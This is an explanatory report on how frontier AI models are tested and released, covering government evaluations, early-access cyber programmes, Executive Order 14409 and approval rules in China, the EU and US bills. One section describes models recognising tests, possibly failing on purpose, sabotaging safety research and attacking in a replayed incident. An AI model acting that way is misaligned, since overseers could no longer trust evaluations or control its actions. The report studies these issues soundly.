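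Such reports can still help a bank judge how soon ordinary criminals will have a given skill, or help a government department decide not to use the model. They count as testing after release, and anyone who treats them as pre-release checks will overestimate how much the American government sees in advance.

### Why a test result is not a safety finding

Time is the most obvious limit. Charnock and colleagues found that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. They put assessments of more than 20 working days at the long end of the range. Evaluators need the extra time because much of their work is finding out why a model failed. It may fail a task because it lacks the skill or because the testers' software cut off its answer, and in a short test they may not be able to tell which.

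Small choices by the testers also change the score. When CAISI ran mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 without the instructions that Z.ai recommends, scores fell by 5 to 10%. CAISI also limits how much text a model may produce on a task, so a model that could have succeeded with a higher limit counts as failing. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's early July report and 24% in its joint report with UK AISI two weeks later. The difference is small, but it could arise without any change to the model's weights.

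Tests can err in either direction. The Last Ones test has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route through, so a model that completes it might still fail to break into a well-defended company. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it a way in.

Government tests also leave some things out and measure others only in part. CAISI's biology test records whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are right. Two tests of the same safeguard can also give different results. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that stated no bad intent but involved building working attacks. A report with only the first result would have made the model look well protected.

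A developer can also change the model after testing ends. It may retrain the model, loosen a filter that annoys customers, or connect the model to new tools. In its published work on Claude Opus 4.5, UK AISI tested a preview version. This is normal for testing before release, but the results may not apply exactly to the released version. If a model's weights are open, anyone who downloads them can change the model. CAISI calls its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound on how easy misuse is, because it only tried wording prompts to get around the model's refusals and did not alter the weights to remove them.

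The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, just as a driver who never speeds during a driving test may speed the next day. This matters most for tests of conduct, such as whether a model will sabotage its user's work, though a model could also hide a skill by failing on purpose.

UK AISI's *Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, published in April 2026, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and confirmed no cases, according to a summary by the website Nexairi Mentis. The preview of Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of being tested than Sonnet 4.5 did. The models also couldn't reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use, which makes the absence of sabotage more convincing.

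The institute's later work on its own cyber incident was less reassuring. When researchers replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 had, but they more often said they were being tested. Either better training or better detection of tests could explain the drop, and the number of attacks alone isn't enough to tell which. Good evaluators can make their tests more realistic, as UK AISI did in April, but they have to do it again for each new generation of models.

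The tests are still useful. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, which is strong evidence of a dangerous capability. The evidence is weaker when testers find nothing dangerous, because they may only have run out of time, tools or ideas.

### The pause in public reports

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Gizmodo summarised the story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, then wrote about the reports to the two White House officials closest to the matter, Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios. His office published the *CAISI Letter* (Senator Budd's office, 2026) on 30 June. In it, Budd credited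 the centre with a leading role in showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones.

CAISI continued to publish reports on Chinese models, covering GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in September. After changing its name, it also issued guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. The Associated Press therefore went too far in November when it described the centre as having stopped publishing.

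The most recent report devoted to an American model in NIST's list of the centre's news is the o1 evaluation of December 2024. It came out a year and a half before the reported pause, so the pause can't explain most of the lack of later ones. The reports on Chinese models do include American scores for comparison, which is how CAISI's figures for Mythos Preview were published.

The pause was reportedly due to the work of implementing the order, which implies that it was meant to be temporary. An agency also has ordinary reasons to withhold some details, since explaining exactly how testers got past a model's safeguards would help other people do the same. But it can leave out the method and still publish the scores, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. When the Associated Press asked about the centre in November, the White House didn't answer the specific questions, according to ABC News, which carried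 the story. The White House instead gave a general statement that pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

The administration has said just as little about the rules for testing under the order. It finished a voluntary framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) the following month. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

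### Who the testers answer to

CAISI has never had much formal independence. It is part of a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. In April 2026 the White House used that control to remove the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer notes that some attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director.

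Two former officials gave the November account of staff reporting informally to a White House office, speaking anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could lead officials to alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. This concern is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that anyone has changed a result. Outsiders would struggle to find such evidence while the centre's reports on American models stay private.

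Others see a benefit in being close to the president, because people with access to the White House may find it easier to ask for more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

The government's answer on this point is brief and second-hand. Reuters, in its report on the plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, said a White House official had told The Information in October that there had been coordination problems. That is plausible because the June order divided AI testing work among several agencies.

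## Recognising early access for governments and chosen partners

A tester studies the model itself and writes a report if it can break into a bank's software. A bank with early access uses the same model to study its own software, so that it can find the hole and close it.

In 2026 most early access was for repairing *vulnerabilities*, flaws in software that an attacker can use to break in or do damage. Repairs are slow because somebody has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, tell whoever maintains the software, write a patch and get users to install it. An attacker only needs one unpatched flaw. If everyone gets a powerful model at the same time, attackers can start searching immediately, while defenders still have to complete all those steps.

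Readers can recognise early access by what the recipients produce. Testers produce scores and warnings about a model, while early users produce repaired software. A developer that lists 50 early users has therefore not shown that any of them checked whether the model is safe to release.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, together with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic chose them all. It had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with American officials, but the announcement mentions no government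 role in admitting partners.

Partners may use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The expected work includes searching code for flaws, examining finished programs without seeing their code, and *penetration testing*, attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Partners reach the model through Anthropic's service or a cloud provider.

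Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits run out, partners pay $25 per million *tokens* (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $125 per million it writes. Reading ten million tokens of code once would cost $250, but a serious search would cost more because it takes many passes.

The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have crashed any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. The maintainers have patched both flaws.

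Anthropic reported in an update that, by 22 May, it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become slower than finding them, so a head start of a few weeks is worth much less to an organisation without the engineers to use it.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the first group had included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new partners maintain software that other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access to the model, because a careless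 partner could let an attacker use it.

Access to Mythos Preview was "early" in the sense that it gave partners a head start over attackers. Anthropic didn't plan to put the model on general sale. It expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, and some of them might release theirs without safeguards against misuse.

Partners may also gain a commercial advantage. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and a rival bank outside the programme had to look for flaws in its own systems with weaker tools.

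In October, Anthropic folded Glasswing into a larger Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers and takes applications from security teams. Existing Glasswing members move to a tier called Specialized Access. Every tier includes Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, and qualifying users face fewer of the filters that block hacking requests. Anthropic originally drew up the list of members in private. The program now looks more like a standing admissions process, although Anthropic still decides who gets in.

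### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent is called Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* dates the launch to June 2026, but CyberScoop had already described Daybreak's tiers in May. Individuals, companies and governments can apply. OpenAI reviews each application, and neither a purchase nor a contract guarantees approval.

Daybreak has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Approved users get fewer refusals than ordinary customers from some models that are already on sale, such as GPT-6 Sol. With the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue users get the same safeguards as everyone else.

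Daybreak Red is for work that looks much more like an attack. It covers authorised penetration testing and writing *exploits* (programs that take advantage of a flaw) to prove that the flaw is real. Organisations with Red access get fewer refusals on Astra and can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model that ordinary customers can't use. They need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Individuals cannot apply for Red.

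According to OpenAI's overview of the programme, individual Blue applicants must be adults with a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Even then OpenAI may turn them down. Approved users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. Security companies that want to do that go through a separate partner programme, in which OpenAI reviews the proposed use and helps build the product and its safeguards.

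Much of Daybreak is therefore not early access in the strict sense. A Blue user with GPT-6 Sol has the same model as the public, with looser safeguards. The cyber models are closer to early access, because only approved organisations can use them, but OpenAI's help pages give no date for a public release. "Restricted access" would describe both more accurately. In either case, OpenAI decides who gets access, and a government applies as a customer.

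Cost can keep defenders out as effectively as an application process. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands*, reported that in September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, to be used over six months. Water and electricity systems, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source projects have priority. Training may matter as much to these groups as the model, since a small water company may have no staff assigned to fix its software.

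### Gold Eagle

Thousands of newly discovered flaws create a coordination problem. Two companies may each spend a week finding the same bug, or a volunteer who maintains open-source software may get 400 reports overnight without knowing which are urgent. The US government launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026 to deal with this.

Companies and other organisations send Gold Eagle flaws they have found with AI. The clearinghouse checks whether each flaw is real, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by urgency. Teams of government and industry engineers then work on the fixes, a senior official said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle also tries to stop different teams from scanning the same software. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* adds that officials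 planned to search for flaws with closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse that distributes information about flaws and patches. It uses AI models but does not test them, and it is not an early-access programme, since a company can benefit without access to an unreleased model. It also has no power over releases. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, describes the government as working "in voluntary collaboration with industry partners", and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the clearinghouse mainly coordinates repairs and does not direct companies to make them.

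Accounts of who runs it vary. At the launch, SC Media reported that the administration had not named an agency to oversee daily operations, while The Record and CyberScoop both reported that it was in the Treasury Department. By September, the law firm Wiley Rein described it in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) as jointly managed by the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect American networks.

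Companies also worry about the consequences of admitting a flaw. A 2015 law protects them from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share information about cyber threats. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and the senior official told reporters that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) promises patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought such promises were overblown but expected some help in deciding what to fix first. That benefit is modest, but useful if patching is the slow part.

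### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Gold Eagle and the government's own early access to models both come from the executive order that the White House issued on 2 June 2026. The order mixes several arrangements, so its clauses need separate labels.

| Clause | What it provides for | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 2(c)(iii) | Helping agencies, states, localities and critical infrastructure get cyber tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate" | Access, which may or may not be early |
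| 2(d) | A clearinghouse for software flaws (Gold Eagle) | Coordination of repairs |
| 3(a) | Classified tests of cyber capabilities and a threshold for designating models | Testing |
| 3(b)(i) | A way for developers to find out whether a model is covered | Testing, by agreement |
| 3(b)(ii) | Government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Priority access, which can include testing |
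| 3(b)(iii) | Joint selection of trusted partners | Early access |
| 3(c) | A statement that section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing | No approval power |
| 5(a) | A statement that agencies keep their existing legal powers | None created; older powers continue |

**Section 2(c)(iii)** is easy to misread because it directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue "Binding Operational Directives". These are CISA's instructions to civilian federal agencies and don't bind AI developers. The clause names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those who should get help, but it doesn't require any company to supply them with a model, and it doesn't mention timing. An agency could satisfy it by helping a hospital buy a product already on sale.

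Section 3(a) sets up a classified benchmarking process to measure what models can do in cyber operations. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop it with advice from other offices. The NSA director makes the determination, but it is slightly unclear what that covers. The clause requires the agencies to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, then assigns "such a determination" to the director, which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both.

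In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads the clause as covering both, and objects that nobody outside would catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have defence contracts and secure facilities, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that adding an assessor would take time and money, but that seems reasonable when developers and the public can't inspect the test.

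Section 3(a) doesn't require developers to submit their models, but a developer can't compare its model with a threshold it isn't allowed to see. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* therefore advises companies whose models have strong cyber capabilities to expect to deal with the government.

The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes this test differently, as a process "against which industry may assess their models". That sounds as if companies can assess their models on their own, but under the order's text the government assesses the models and shares the results "as appropriate".

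Section 3(b) contains the voluntary framework. Section 3(b)(i) lets a developer ask, while still building a model, whether the model will count as covered. Section 3(b)(ii) lets the developer give the government access to the model, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. That clause does not specify the purpose of the access, so officials might test the model, use it to repair government systems, or do both.

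The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also interprets the 30 days as the period before release to "other trusted partners", not before general release. The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner too, the one that gets access first.

Suppose a developer plans to give trusted partners a model on 1 October and release it to the public on 1 December. The government could have it from 1 September, three months before the public, although the window lasts only 30 days. The order doesn't specify how long the partners' stage lasts or whether officials must stop using the model on 1 October. It also doesn't specify what happens if a developer skips the partners' stage, which would leave no partner release date from which to count back the 30 days. The framework or a contract would have to settle these points.

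Under 3(b)(iii), developers "collaborate" with the government to select the trusted partners. The clause doesn't specify who decides if they disagree, which matters because of later reports that officials were approving companies' partner lists. The order also sets no qualifications for partners. Liu recommends that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a utility could at least find out whether it is eligible.

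TechTarget doubts whether the framework will prove voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies or want to.

Section 3(c) of the order prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for creating a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. But the clause covers only "this section" and does not ban such requirements. Congress could still pass a licensing law. An agency could also use a power it already has under another statute, because section 5(a) leaves those powers intact. Later that June, the government used export controls, which did not depend on section 3, to take two Anthropic models off the market.

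The White House's fact sheet says that "nothing shall be construed" to authorise licensing but leaves out the words "in this section", which limit the clause's scope. A reader could easily mistake the clause for a general promise that the government won't restrict releases.

Under Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer couldn't sue them for breaking the order. It would have to base its claim on a contract or another law.

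### From the May draft to the signed order

A May draft gave the government 90 days, according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. The administration pulled the draft over fears that it would make American companies less competitive with China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank cited in *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30 day government review* (2026).

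The difference between 90 days and 30 is large in this industry. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July and had released its successor, GPT-6 Astra, by late September, less than 80 days later. A 90-day review could have lasted longer than GPT-5.6 was the company's best model.

It is unclear whether any draft would have made the review mandatory. Officials had discussed a formal review with a possible veto that spring, but that plan may not have reached the draft. The 90-day figure doesn't settle the question, because a review of any length can be voluntary or mandatory. It is safe to say that the signed order shortened the government's window and is voluntary on its face.

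### The framework nobody has published

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. A White House official told Axios that they finished on time (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but the White House did not publish it.

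Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop*, which relied on unnamed people briefed on the meetings. They said a covered frontier model is closed (the developer keeps the weights) and has both state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either of those last two conditions. The signed order ties designation to cyber capabilities and doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, so the framework seems to have limited the programme to closed models but made it less clear which capabilities and risks qualify.

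Leaving out open models is the most questionable choice. Early access is most useful for these models because nobody can recall weights once they are published. But there are practical reasons to exclude them. The Chinese companies behind the strongest open models would be unlikely to volunteer, and American developers of open models feared restrictions on publishing. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

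During the 30 days, the government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who did. Such rules protect the developer's trade secrets. They also protect the public, because someone who stole an unreleased model from a government office would have it before most defenders did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, which makes it harder for a developer to know whose opinion counts.

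Officials also encouraged companies to hand over versions as close as possible to the public release. The government learns more about what people will use by testing a nearly finished model, but the developer then has less time to fix anything the testers find.

The administration has hardly defended keeping all this private. The official who spoke to Axios said that a document being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Secrecy about the benchmark is easier to justify. A published threshold could show foreign governments which abilities worry the NSA most, and a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could train its model to score just below it. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the framework's ordinary rules, such as how long officials may keep a model or how a company applies to be a trusted partner, since an attacker would learn little from them.

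Companies outside the meetings need to know those rules to plan. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that firms without an invitation still did not know what the framework said. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. A large company that helped shape the rules can plan its launches around them, while a start-up may learn only weeks before a launch that its model is covered.

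Accounts differ on how far officials shut out smaller companies. Stan relays a Semafor report that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source developers. But Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that "a variety of smaller companies" attended on 4 August. Both could be true if officials invited a few. The White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had seen the draft, but did not name them.

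Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to governing AI through "secret, voluntary rules" and called the decision not to publish them "baffling". Secrecy and voluntariness make each other worse, because outsiders can't tell whether a company followed rules they haven't read. A company that quietly declines to take part may therefore lose no customers.

### Which government goes first

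On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which carried a Reuters account, gives Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) notes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

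The senior official gave Politico two reasons: the companies are American, and the White House wanted to secure American systems before anyone shared the models with partners. In this report's terms, the United States was asking for priority access. The British wanted the models for testing, which news stories often also call "early access".

Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It did not give Claude Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged. In its announcement, the company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. It added that it was working with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad.

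*White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK* (Koopman, 2026) reported that De Zoete also said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The senior official had described putting American review first as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Both statements can be true if American testers finished with Astra before the British started; otherwise, the policy had at least one exception.

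None of these accounts mentions a law that required the companies to comply, so "request" is the right word. But the same government had blocked Anthropic from giving its latest models to foreign nationals a few months earlier, so a company might reasonably hesitate to refuse.

The order of access affects the quality of the testing. If the launch date is fixed and American officials use their full 30 days, British testers get whatever time remains. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and a long wait could leave it with no time at all. The developer would then lose a second opinion when it could most easily act on it. The case for giving American officials access first is strongest if a model can find serious flaws in their government's systems and they need time to fix them, but that doesn't obviously require withholding the model from an allied testing body that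 could protect it just as carefully.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the September request and that American developers could again give UK AISI models before release. Reuters relayed the story in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to its questions. The evidence for the reversal is therefore one newspaper's account, but a description of the September request should still mention the reported reversal.

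The European Union's position is less clear. In August, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner under the framework. The EU declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

Companies abroad have had more success, since Anthropic's June expansion covered more than 15 countries. A European government can also apply to OpenAI, which invites applications from governments on its Daybreak page and doesn't limit them to the US government. The European Commission can evaluate models under the AI Act, but an evaluation would only give officials in Brussels a test result. A hospital in Lyon would still need access to the model, or to somebody else's patches, to repair its systems before attackers had the same tool.

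## Recognising formal approval in laws and bills

China comes closest to requiring approval before AI is released, although it officially calls this a filing requirement. In the United States, several bills that sound like licensing would let the developer decide whether to release.

### China's filing requirement

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use. Under Article 17, the provider of any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers almost every public chatbot.

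The provider first tests its own model. China's cybersecurity standards committee set the pass marks in a 2024 document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. People must check at least 4,000 samples of the training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable. The provider then puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

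Next, the provider sends the results to the CAC's office in its province, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials there test the model themselves and pass the file to the national CAC, which decides whether to issue a filing number. A company that only builds an app on another company's filed model goes through a simpler local registration. At the end of 2024, the CAC counted 302 filed services, including 238 added that year.

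Read literally, Article 17 imposes a reporting duty rather than an approval requirement. It uses the filing procedure from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which require a provider to file within ten working days *after* launching a service.

In practice, companies wait for the number and do not treat a lack of response from the CAC as consent. Baidu had limited its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users since March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, once the first group of companies had clearance. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the Financial Times, in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), that its model had failed the review the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that passing took months.

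For public services in mainland China, then, the system works as approval before release, and the provider bears the burden of proof. The law requires the assessment and the filing, but officials have added the wait before release in practice, so the system is only partly de facto licensing.

The Chinese review differs from the American tests in the risks it covers as well as its legal force. Most of the 31 risks in the 2024 document concern what a model might say, such as violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, and breaches of trade secrets or privacy. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The measures also regulate services, not weights, and do not expressly require permission to publish a model's weights on a foreign website. A CAC filing number is therefore poor evidence that anyone has checked an open-weight Chinese model for the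 dangers that worry American and British testers.

### The European Union's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models, and people often mistake the first for the second.

A *high-risk system* is an AI product that has a sensitive purpose, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets credit, or that is a safety component in a product such as a lift or a medical device. Before selling one, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. For most of the sensitive purposes, the provider self-certifies by doing the check itself, signing a declaration and adding the CE mark.

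Some biometric systems, and many products that already needed an outside check, must be assessed by a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. Where the law requires a certificate from that body, selling without one is unlawful. The certificate is therefore a form of approval, although the body is often a private company. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. The Act originally set August 2026 as the main starting date for the high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so anyone relying on a date should check the current text.

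Under the EU AI Act, a frontier model is not in itself a high-risk system. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documents, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations belongs in this category.

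The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet that threshold. This is notification without a waiting period, so the launch date doesn't depend on a reply. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to send the Commission a report on the model's risks around the time of release, and they don't need a reply to that either.

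The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, and if the answers are inadequate or it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts. It may ask for access through the developer's service or by other technical means, including the source code. It can then request that the provider fix a breach, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. The Act calls these requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can challenge fines at the EU's Court of Justice.

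If a developer launches a very large model in Paris without telling the Commission that it exists, the developer has broken the notification rule and may be fined. But the Act does not require the Commission's consent before launch, so the model stays on sale unless the provider withdraws it or the Commission opens a case and acts. The Commission has a power to withdraw models, backed by large fines, and it is wrong to describe this as European "pre-approval" of frontier models.

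### American proposals, from disclosure to prohibition

No American law requires AI models in general to be approved before release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 2027, and neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

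Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The comparison below covers four of the main proposals.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | Who has to prove what | If officials say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | Developing frontier models, with duties that grow with the developer's size | The developer decides on release | The developer documents its risks and independent auditors check | Release can go ahead |
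| Draft that Anthropic circulated (October 2026) | An imminent catastrophic risk | A court | The government must prove the risk | Release can go ahead |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill, September 2025) | Training a model with more than 10^26 calculations | The Energy Department runs the tests but doesn't rule on release | The developer must supply what the department asks for, but there is no pass mark | A developer that is taking part can release |
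| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Building superintelligence or a system with listed "precursor" traits | Congress, through the ban itself | Proof of safety would not lift the ban | The system stays illegal |

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main tools as model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) suggests the bill could become the country's first comprehensive framework for frontier AI. However, none of the listed tools is a formal approval, and even a comprehensive framework may not include one.

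Seven weeks before introducing the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and his cosponsor Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It appeared in the same week as OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, as Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The draft would stop states from enforcing certain AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, and one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Overriding state law, or *preemption*, determines which government may regulate. A preemption clause can appear in a bill that requires approval or in one that requires nothing, so it doesn't help to classify either.

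Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model, but only through a court. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates found the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

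The standard of proof matters more than the power to block. If testers found that a model could take over small, poorly defended company networks in one attempt out of ten, that would be alarming, but a government lawyer would struggle to show that a catastrophe was imminent. Because of that uncertainty, the model would stay on the market under Anthropic's draft, whereas an approval law would keep it off until the developer had better evidence.

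Senators negotiating a separate bill wanted something stronger. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models. A power to block models does not require developers to get approval before release. Unless the law adds a waiting period, a developer can release its model until officials use the power, so officials have to notice the danger in time.

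Two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is the hardest of these to classify. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying advanced AI systems unless they take part. Violators would owe at least $1 million a day. The department could ask for code, training data and weights.

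This is mandatory testing, although it resembles approval because it forbids deployment unless the developer takes part. The bill sets no score that a model must reach and doesn't require developers to wait for an official decision, so a developer could release a model that did badly in every test. However, officials could argue that a company refusing one more test has stopped taking part, which would turn the duty to cooperate into something like a veto. The senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill a year later, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

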